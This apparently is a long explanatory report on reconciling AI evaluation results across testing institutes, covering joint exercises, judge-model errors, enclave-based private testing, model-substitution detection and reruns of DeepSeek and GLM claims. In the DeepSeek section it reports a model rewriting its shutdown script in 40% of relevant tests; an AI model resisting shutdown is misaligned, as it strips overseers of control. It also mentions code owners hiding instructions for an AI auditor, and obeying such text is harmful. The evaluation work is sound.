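| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US scores differ by 9.4 points, almost twenty times the standard error of the difference. Each score validly measures something different about the model, so there was no error to fix. The Network reported the spread across prompting strategies, which is more informative than an average of the three scores would have been.

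The experiment can't show what made the American prompt better, because that prompt added both reasoning and detailed instructions, and the US team had also spent longer refining it. Separating these effects would take at least one more run, with reasoning but only basic instructions.

A reader could not tell from the scores alone that the GSM8K gap was mostly accidental and the SQuAD gap was planned. The institutes concluded that future exercises could benefit from pre-registration, in which evaluators agree on their methods before collecting results.

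### The second exercise: ten languages

Only the American institute ran the pilot's remaining benchmark, a set of exam questions in 14 languages. Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at languages more closely. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of that exercise.

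*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different inference environments. The team also compared three runs in English and two in Japanese, and found them consistent enough to base its analysis on a single run per language.

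A judge model marked the answers, and people at the institutes checked its marks. They disagreed with it on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. Errors of this size matter because the differences between languages were no larger, with safety in the other languages within about 10 to 15 points of English. Vij and colleagues used the human marks for their headline results.

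Some questions also had different correct answers in different countries. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. Helping was therefore harmless by that standard, and an institute that copied the original marking guide would have marked a correct answer as unsafe.

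### The third exercise: agents

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the results of a third exercise in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents, and the full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

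The work had two strands. Singapore led the first, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and ran the main tests on Moonshot. France and South Korea ran their own variations, Kenya wrote ten new tasks, and the institutes shared the translation and human marking. The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity, and ran its tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

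An exercise with nine participants therefore doesn't produce nine independent scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of all three exercises. Singapore and the UK ran models in all three, Australia in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU in one each. The records show no model runs by Canada or Kenya, though they may be incomplete.

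#### Which settings mattered

The cybersecurity strand used 40 challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from an easier one, Intercode. The institutes tested two open-weight models, labelled Model E and Model F in the report. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time, so the exercise mainly compared settings rather than sites.

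| Setting | Variations | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | Not significant |
| Tools | Python tool or command-line tools removed | Not significant |

The choice of benchmark had a larger effect than any of these settings. Increasing the number of attempts to about five reduced the uncertainty, but going from five to ten made little further difference.

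Two sites may still need to match a setting even if its effect was "not significant." On Intercode, the new prompts lowered average scores by about 1 to 6 points. The overall effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero when both agents and both benchmarks were combined, but a 6-point shift on one benchmark would be enough to fail many reruns.

Settings can also interact. Agents that lost their Python tool often ran Python from the command line instead. This kept many of their scores up, but on Intercode it raised token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. At a site with a much smaller token budget, the missing tool could have lowered scores a lot.

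The report contradicts itself about temperature. The detailed analysis shows Model E's performance declining at high temperatures, but the list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also names Model F. The detailed analysis is more believable because it includes the measurements and a plausible cause. Model F's sampling settings, top_p and top_k, restricted it to the more probable tokens at every step, while Model E had no such restriction. Two sites that both record "temperature 1.0" may therefore sample quite differently if they leave top_p and top_k at their defaults.

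In the other strand, South Korea varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on how safely it behaved. In the pilot, however, the prompt had a large effect on SQuAD results. Together, these findings suggest that evaluators can't know in advance which settings will matter. Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials on a few representative tasks before the full test.

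#### Faults in the virtual machines

Some agents failed because of faults in their test environment. On one Intercode task, both agents failed all ten attempts. In the transcript the team examined, the agent couldn't download a file because the virtual machine failed to look up the internet address, although the file opened in a web browser. The prompt for another task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

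A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In runs at a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved about 68% of attempts and Model F about 57%. If the fault rates were the same in those runs and every affected attempt had succeeded, Model E would have gained about 4 points and Model F about 17, putting Model F slightly ahead. These gains are upper limits, because the agents could have solved the tasks another way and many attempts would have failed regardless. Even so, the ranking of the two models on Intercode is uncertain until someone repairs the environment and repeats the runs.

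Faults can also make an agent look safer. On the leak tests, Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to weaker ability, because the agents often failed to operate the translated tools and so couldn't finish the harmful task. In Telugu, some agents changed names back into English letters, which caused errors because the tools required an exact match.

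#### Disagreement between judges and people

The fraud and leak tests used two judge models, which disagreed with the human markers on an average of about 23% and 28% of responses, according to UK AISI. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. They were generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers.

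Readers can't tell from the disagreement rate alone how wrong the final score is. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 18 of 100 responses and wrongly fails 5. It disagrees with people on 23, and its pass rate is 13 points too high. If it wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 11, it also disagrees on 23, but its pass rate is one point too high. Evaluators should report wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Two sites that use the same judge can agree on a wrong score, just as they can when they share a framework that has a bug.

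Even the disagreement rate depends on which responses are counted. The report's chapter on Mandarin gives rates of up to 65%, far above the maximum in the main text. The main figures leave out responses that the human markers considered impossible to assess, and the Mandarin chapter appears to count them.

#### No published exercise since

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint exercise after these three. The Network has worked on written guidance instead.

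### A procedure for reconciling scores

The exercises suggest an order of work for two or more institutes that want to run the same test. The institutes start with the checks that take the least effort, and they agree on the rules before they know which result those rules will favour.

1. **Agree on the settings in writing.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators review and approve the planned experiments, and a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. The plan should cover the worked examples in the prompt, all sampling settings, the length limits, the parsing rule, the number of runs and the treatment of crashes. It should also state the tolerance, and list any settings that the sites will vary on purpose.

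2. **Compare the scorers without running the model.** Every site marks the same 50 or so stored answers, including one that breaks off early and several with unusual number formats. If the scorer is a judge model, people at each site should mark the answers too.

3. **Run a small shared sample.** Every site asks the same 50 to 100 questions, at least twice. Singapore's faults affected about 6% of the GSM8K questions, so a sample of this size would very probably have included at least one. The average score on 50 questions is too noisy to reveal such a fault, so the sites have to compare individual answers. For agents, each site should also run the reference solutions to check that the environment works.

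4. **Exchange logs and sort the disagreements.** The institutes list every question on which their marks differ and look for the first point at which the two logs diverge. If the finished prompts differ, the cause may be the template or the examples. If the answers match and the marks don't, it is the scorer. An answer that stops at the length limit or a tool that returns an error is also easy to spot. The remaining disagreements come from sampling or from the way each site serves the model. Two runs at the same site show how many to expect by chance. If a site disagrees with itself on 15 questions and with the other site on 37, chance explains fewer than half. For dangerous subjects, the sites may have to exchange these logs privately. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold details such as test data on biological or chemical weapons.

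5. **Fix faults at every site, including those that raise a score.** It is tempting to search only the lowest-scoring site's logs and to stop as soon as the scores agree, but this can leave both sites with the same wrong number. The institutes should judge each repair by the transcripts, then repeat the shared sample and keep the old logs. They should also publish the scores from before and after the repairs, as the Network did for Singapore.

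6. **Run the full test several times and report the remaining spread.** Suppose three runs at one site score 95.1%, 95.3% and 95.5%, and three at another score 94.2%, 94.4% and 94.6%. The runs at each site have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the gap of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/3), or about 0.16. The gap is almost certainly real, but if the agreed tolerance is two points, the sites still agree well enough. A small test can have the opposite problem. With 156 tasks per site, as in the third exercise, and pass rates near 40%, a gap of one point has a margin of about ±11 points if the runs are independent. The sites can claim agreement only if the whole range lies within the tolerance. Their report should give each site's score, the spread between its own runs, the gap with its margin, and the number of disagreements in each direction that nobody could explain.

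## Testing when the model or the questions must stay secret

The joint exercises used open-weight models, and the institutes could exchange complete logs. Many disputed claims instead require mutual privacy, because the developer and the evaluator each have something to keep secret. The developer protects the weights because a competitor could copy them and a criminal could run them without safeguards. The evaluator hides its questions to keep them out of training data, and because questions about weapons or computer attacks can themselves be dangerous. The two sides may also distrust each other's machines. A developer that runs the test could swap the model or change the score, and hackers could steal the weights from an evaluator that runs it.

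A computer running a model must hold both the question and the model's weights in memory, and whoever controls the computer can normally read both. The four main arrangements give that control to different parties.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What has to be portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The connection to the interface |
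| Evaluator's software on the developer's premises | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The whole evaluation |
| Closed government testbed | Testbed operator and whoever supplied the data | Testbed operator and developer | The model and its inference software |
| Protected hardware with attestation | Evaluator | Developer | The evaluation, the model and its inference software |

### Testing over the developer's interface

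In a test over the interface, the evaluator keeps the framework, the correct answers and the scorer on its own machines and sends only the prompts. The developer can still store the prompts and work out the answers. It may promise not to, but the evaluator can't check whether it keeps that promise.

A partial remedy is to split the questions at random and use only half. Suppose a later model scores 80% on the used half and 65% on the unused half, although earlier models scored equally well on both. With a few hundred questions in each half, a leak is the most likely explanation.

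For open-weight models, a separate hosting company can keep the questions away from the developer. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes a request for such hosts on behalf of CAISI, the American testing centre. In its notice, the Department of Commerce asks for a host that doesn't retain inference data, and for direct access to GPUs and prompting without a chat template. The last two would let the centre rule out many set-up faults itself.

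### Checking which model answers

An evaluator who tests over an interface also needs to know that it serves the stated model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a statistical test for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The evaluator sends 200 prompts, keeps the replies, and uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each reply is:

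z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. Hₜ is the average surprise at that point under the copy's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance. Replies from the claimed model should have z values scattered around zero. A different model is more likely to produce words that the claimed model would almost never produce, which gives a large positive z.

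Honest hosts also choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), often without documenting them. These choices shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution makes only some replies unusual. The test therefore picks the temperature at which the 200 z values add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. To find out how high this count can go by chance, the evaluator generates replies with its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and sets a threshold for each. The evaluator flags the host only if the count exceeds the highest threshold.

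On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Each audit cost under $0.16 in interface charges. An evaluator who wants to avoid false accusations can require two flags from separate sets of prompts, which would reduce a 6.9% false-alarm rate to about 0.5% but also a 69% detection rate to about 48%.

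The test can miss a substitute closely related to the claimed model. With typical user settings, it never detected the substitution when the older Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B. When 25% were replaced, the test detected the substitution 7% of the time. It could likewise miss the difference if a developer evaluated one version of a model and released a slightly different one.

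Compressed copies are also hard to identify. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that the chance of detecting one depends on both the prompt and the model. A failed identity test doesn't prove fraud, because honestly served copies can differ numerically. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study by Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services it audited deviated from the reference weights.

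*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a secret model. The outsider can instead save samples of the model's output and compare them with later ones. *One Token Is Enough* proposes doing this cheaply with one-token answers, since a model consistently gives some answers more often than others, such as certain numbers when asked for a random one. This comparison can show that the service has changed since the first samples, but not whether it ever served the model in the developer's report.

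### Running the evaluator's software on the developer's premises

A developer can let the evaluator's software run inside the developer's own network, which can give the evaluator access to much more than the model's text output. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe access as "de facto white-box" when evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Evaluators could then study the model's internal activity or fine-tune it to see whether a dangerous ability emerges.

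The whole evaluation has to be portable, including the framework, the sandbox images, the scorer and any judge model. The developer will probably block outside connections, so the evaluation must run without downloading anything. The evaluator should rehearse on an open-weight model with the network turned off, because time on the developer's machines may be short.

During an on-site evaluation, the developer still controls the computer and can read the prompts. The evaluator can protect the correct answers by scoring the raw outputs off-site. It can also ask for a checksum of the weights, but the developer's machine calculates that checksum, so a dishonest developer could supply a false one. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format but currently unfeasible, and they concentrate on ways to secure remote tests.

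### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

Developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about a dangerous pathogen and answers the other five correctly. This shows that its safeguards usually work, but it shows very little about what the model knows. Without safeguards it might answer 80 correctly, which is the more relevant number if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights. An outsider who reruns the test on the public version would get 5%, and both scores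 would be correct because they measure different versions of the model.

The agreements also support tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they can then use questions that contain secret information. But the software has to work on isolated machines, and the logs may have to stay there, in which case outsiders couldn't use them to resolve a disagreement. NIST's announcement doesn't specify who operates the machines, so it's unclear whether the developer can see the questions.

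### A closed testbed: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In sequestered testing, the evaluator hides the questions from the developer and runs the model in a closed environment. NIST launched a general programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules, though NIST will take only a few new tests and models at first.

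NIST runs the models, scores the outputs and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. It protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. According to the questions and answers in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a model must "adhere to the API" and meet the evaluation criteria, but they don't describe that interface or the hardware behind it. Before preparing a model, a developer should therefore ask NIST which chips and inference software it will use.

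The programme started with three image tests, on all of which lower scores are better. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for only one model, "Example Model 1", which the *AITE Overview* identifies only as an open-source model from autumn 2025.

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Give the probabilities that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30), mean squared error |
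| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572), average error rate |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104), weighted cost |

The genomics score is worse than chance. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) defines it as the average of two error rates, one for correct lists and one for incorrect lists. A program that always answered "correct" would get every correct list right and every incorrect list wrong, for a score of 0.5. The model may be bad at the task, or it may have misunderstood the prompt or answered in an unexpected format. Readers can't tell which from the published score, though they could from the transcripts.

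The public safety score combines two error rates into one number. The formula in NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) adds the share of missed events to 1,980 times the false-alarm rate, so even one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66. If NIST used this formula, a score of 0.069 means that the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. Readers couldn't tell how much of a higher score came from each kind of error.

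NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, from another programme, gives much more detailed submission rules for systems that write text or detect AI-written text. Participants put the whole system, including the weights, in a Docker image, and NIST runs it on its own servers with the network turned off. The system reads its input from one folder and writes its output to another. It must use fixed sampling settings and give the same output for the same input. Participants also supply the build files and an estimate of the memory, processors and GPUs the system needs.

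Some of these rules would cause problems in a test of frontier models. The container image would be enormous, and fixed sampling settings with repeatable output can conflict with the developer's recommended settings. NIST allows some systems to call approved models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google over a restricted connection, but the prompts then reach a machine outside the container. The challenge also excludes models of non-American origin, so it couldn't be used to check claims about DeepSeek or Kimi.

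Faults are harder to find in a closed testbed because participants can't watch the run. The Text Challenge includes a rehearsal on sample data for this reason. Scoring rules can also hide failed runs. An older NIST testbed for software that detects hidden sabotage in AI models counts a missing answer as a probability of 0.5, so a program that ran out of time gets the same score as one that answered 0.5.

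Repeated submissions can also reveal the hidden answers. If a developer changes one answer and the score rises, the developer learns that the new answer is right. Limiting submissions, as in the Text Challenge, and rounding scores make this harder.

AITE's current tasks don't check claims about dangerous abilities, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on other data. A developer also has to trust NIST with its model's weights. A good result doesn't prove that the developer's customers use the same model that NIST tested.

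### How attestation works

Protected hardware could make that connection without giving either side access to the other's secrets. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which uses encrypted memory that even the computer's operator can't read. With attestation, the chip signs a statement that includes a hash (a checksum, like a container image's digest) of the software it has loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the person relying on the statement has to check that the signature is valid, the hash matches approved software, and the statement is new rather than a copy of an old one.

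Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a model to its test result. The procedure works as follows:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the evaluation's code and questions. The basic software for the enclave is public, so anyone can build it and calculate its hash.
2. The enclave starts this software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the software's hash and the public key.
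3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the code and questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the test in an inner sandbox so that neither party's files can interfere with the measurements.
5. The enclave releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes this statement in a public log.
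6. When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads it into another enclave, which stops if the hash doesn't match the tested model. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

Without the last step, the result applies to a particular file, but users can't tell whether that file is the one used to answer their requests. The hashes should also cover everything else that affects the answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the system prompt in its signed record. An evaluator would also want the record to include the sampling settings and any safeguards outside the model.

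### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and used it to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Per 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the cost ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the GPU, and the enclave multiplies that cost by another 2.2.

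Limited memory also forced the team to compress the weights to 4 bits. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave and 58.9% at 16 bits on the GPU, where it could also take in more text. A genuine signed result can therefore understate what the full model can do.

GPUs with built-in protection add much less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with eight B200 chips. Protection slowed inference by about 1–3% with a good configuration, but the slowdown could reach 30–40% with standard inference software, or with long prompts and short answers.

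Much of that penalty comes from the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as without protection. Recording the commands beforehand and submitting them together reduced that to 1.04 times. Protection also disables some communication between GPUs, so the software may switch to different routines. An evaluator should therefore run the acceptance test in protected mode too.

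Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in this technology, though they note that Nvidia independently reports similar overhead. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes, and they assumed that the protection works.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports two tests in which Google DeepMind and outside evaluators used this approach on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private questions. One test, in partnership with the audit organisation AVERI, used the AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The other used prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute for eliciting content that is harmful in Singapore. The system combined encrypted memory with PySyft, software that enforces rules about what each party may learn. These tests show that private evaluation can work outside a laboratory,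 but a small model from 2025 is much easier to host than the largest current models.

### What a signed result leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that a program does what its owner claims. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that if the program is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever supplied the expected hash. The developer has reason to worry because the evaluator's secret code will run next to the model's weights. Imamura proposes running automated checks on the source code inside an enclave and publishing a signed verdict. A second signed statement would prove that the finished program was built from that code.

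*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads private code in an enclave and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The code's owner could hide instructions to the auditor in the code, but only before the audit began, and the instructions would remain in the signed transcript.

Enclaves have had security flaws, and everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker, which is a serious problem if the developer and the evaluator are in rival countries. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. Faking a result would then require compromising every maker's hardware, but the secrets would leak if any one failed. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) replaces trust in the chip with a mathematical proof that some set of secret weights achieves the reported score. The method still reveals the model's general architecture,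 and Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower.

Releasing only one overall result protects the weights well. A percentage with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry only about 13 bits, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 280 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter. But it would also have hidden Singapore's fault in the GSM8K test, which the institutes found by reading transcripts. The parties can first run a public benchmark in the enclave and release its full logs. For the secret test, they can agree to release the numbers of refusals, cut-off answers and answers the scorer couldn't read, which would reveal many faults at little risk.

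### The argument over deeper access

How much of the model an evaluator should see is a separate question from who controls the machine. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which evaluators see only what the model writes, from grey-box access, which adds some internal information, and white-box access, which adds much more. Giving outsiders no access before release has the lowest security risk and takes the least staff time. The risk grows with each level of access.

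Even token scores can reveal trade secrets. A language model typically calculates its scores for 100,000 or more possible tokens from a list of only a few thousand internal numbers. Someone with the complete scores for enough prompts can work out the length of that list, and so the width of the model's layers. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that states and other capable attackers could use remote evaluations to steal or manipulate a model.

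The main reply is that prompting alone misses too much. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single pass through the model, although not the chance of the same answer in other words. Evaluators can also use white-box methods to look for hidden triggers that none of the test prompts contain.

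Tlaie and Farrell argue that developers can manage the risk with secure enclaves, strict rules for visits and confidentiality agreements. They also cite European rules that give auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and data, and others that require outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. These precedents support outside scrutiny in general, but a stolen frontier model could do more damage than a stolen design for a medical device.

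The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending a model's weights to an evaluator, but a much weaker one against running the evaluator's code on the developer's own machines and releasing only agreed outputs. Black-box access is usually enough to check a published benchmark score. If the developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the evaluator should at least be able to fine-tune the model and test it without safeguards, and the developer can allow both while keeping the weights on its own machines.

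## Checking a developer's claim by a rerun

Many published claims are too vague for any test result to contradict. "Competitive with leading models" doesn't specify which models, which benchmarks, or how far behind a model could be and still count as competitive. Before running the test, an outsider has to make such a claim precise and decide which results would count against it.

### The procedure

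1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out false. Name the model version, the benchmark and its version, the metric, the score and the tolerance. One sentence in a launch announcement may contain several claims. "Our model scores 80%, which puts it level with model Y" makes one claim about a score and another about a comparison, and the first can be true when the second is false.

2. List the settings on which the score depends, such as the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the sandbox's resources. Mark each one as published, confirmed by the developer or guessed. If the scores later disagree, the guesses are the first suspects.

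3. Confirm the model version. "DeepSeek V4 Pro" can mean version 0424 or version 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, compares the two and finds the newer one substantially safer. The evaluator also has to know whether the claim is about the bare model or the guarded service. In tests of whether the model would let itself be shut down, version 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

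4. Run the test under the developer's settings, on a set-up that has already passed an acceptance test on other benchmarks. This checks the reported number.

5. Run it again under a common set-up, the same for every model in the comparison. This checks whether the model's rank depends on settings that favour it.

6. Classify the result. The claim is confirmed if the whole margin of error around the gap lies within the tolerance. It is contradicted if the whole margin lies outside and the evaluator has ruled out differences in the settings. Anything else is undecided.

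"Contradicted" means that the reported result doesn't hold under the stated conditions. The cause may be an honest mistake in a script rather than a lie by the developer.

The sixth step needs a different rule if the developer claims that its model *can't* do something. One well-documented success contradicts the claim, but how strongly failures support it depends on how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed. If a model fails all of 60 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, and a better prompt or scaffold might raise that rate.

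### A gap of four points

Suppose a developer reports that its agent solved 80% of 500 tasks, and an outsider who repeats the test gets 76%. The two standard errors are √(0.80 × 0.20/500), or 1.8 points, and √(0.76 × 0.24/500), or 1.9 points. If the runs were independent, the 4-point gap would have a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. The gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

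This result is inconclusive. Both runs used the same 500 tasks, so the outsider should ask the developer for its result on each task and compare the runs task by task. Suppose 30 tasks were solved only in the developer's run and 10 only in the outsider's. The standard error of the four-point gap then falls to about 1.25 points, which makes the gap 3.2 standard errors. If the counts were 70 and 50, the gap would still be four points but only 1.8 standard errors.

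Even a gap that chance can't explain may come from the sandbox's resources, as Anthropic's 6-point shift on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did. If the outsider's memory limit was lower than the developer's, the outsider should rerun the 30 tasks that only the developer's agent solved under both limits and compare the results. Rerunning them only under the higher limit would overstate the effect of memory, because some would succeed on a second attempt anyway.

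Suppose the limits match, and the parties had agreed on a tolerance of three points. With the split of 30 and 10, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the claim is still undecided because the interval lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside. If each side ran the test ten times and the average gap stayed at four points, the standard error would be about 0.4 points or less. The interval would then run from 3.2 to 4.8, which would contradict the claim. With a tolerance of five points, the same data would confirm it, so the parties can't be allowed to choose the tolerance afterwards.

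### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the American testing centre, published its most recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran the open weights on rented Nvidia chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings for sampling, length limits and the system prompt. To rule out faults in the set-up, it first repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the reported score. The table shows some of its results.

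| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 41% |
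| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | – |

The claim about GPQA-Diamond held, but the broader claim of parity failed on the set of benchmarks CAISI had chosen before seeing the results.

CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fitted these values to all the results and converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro would solve about a quarter of the time a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time. The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4 Pro's ability with the trend for American models.

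The two conclusions could differ even if every score DeepSeek reported was accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different benchmarks. DeepSeek had published no score for most of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell well behind, so CAISI mainly ran new tests, with one rerun to check the test setup.

That check was narrow. GPQA-Diamond is small enough that a score near 90% has a standard error of about two points, so a fault that lowered V4 Pro's score by two or three points could have gone unnoticed. It is also a multiple-choice test, so an error in handling tool calls wouldn't affect it but could lower the scores on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where the model works as an agent. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent scores as well would have made the conclusion harder to dispute. CAISI did give every model the same type of agent and the same token budgets, which makes the comparison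 fair in one sense, but V4 Pro might do better in a scaffold built for it.

CAISI's conclusions about DeepSeek have also changed between models, so an evaluation of one version is weak evidence about its successor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that earlier DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance. The later V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI considered most comparable.

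By early December, NIST's list of updates included no CAISI evaluation of a later DeepSeek model. Readers therefore had less outside evidence about V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in September with benchmark scores above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside evidence suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead. By the rule above, the claim that V4.1 Flash leads is undecided.

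### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) prints the developer's claims next to the centre's own findings. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. Z.ai had also placed it "between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 under similar token consumption," but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

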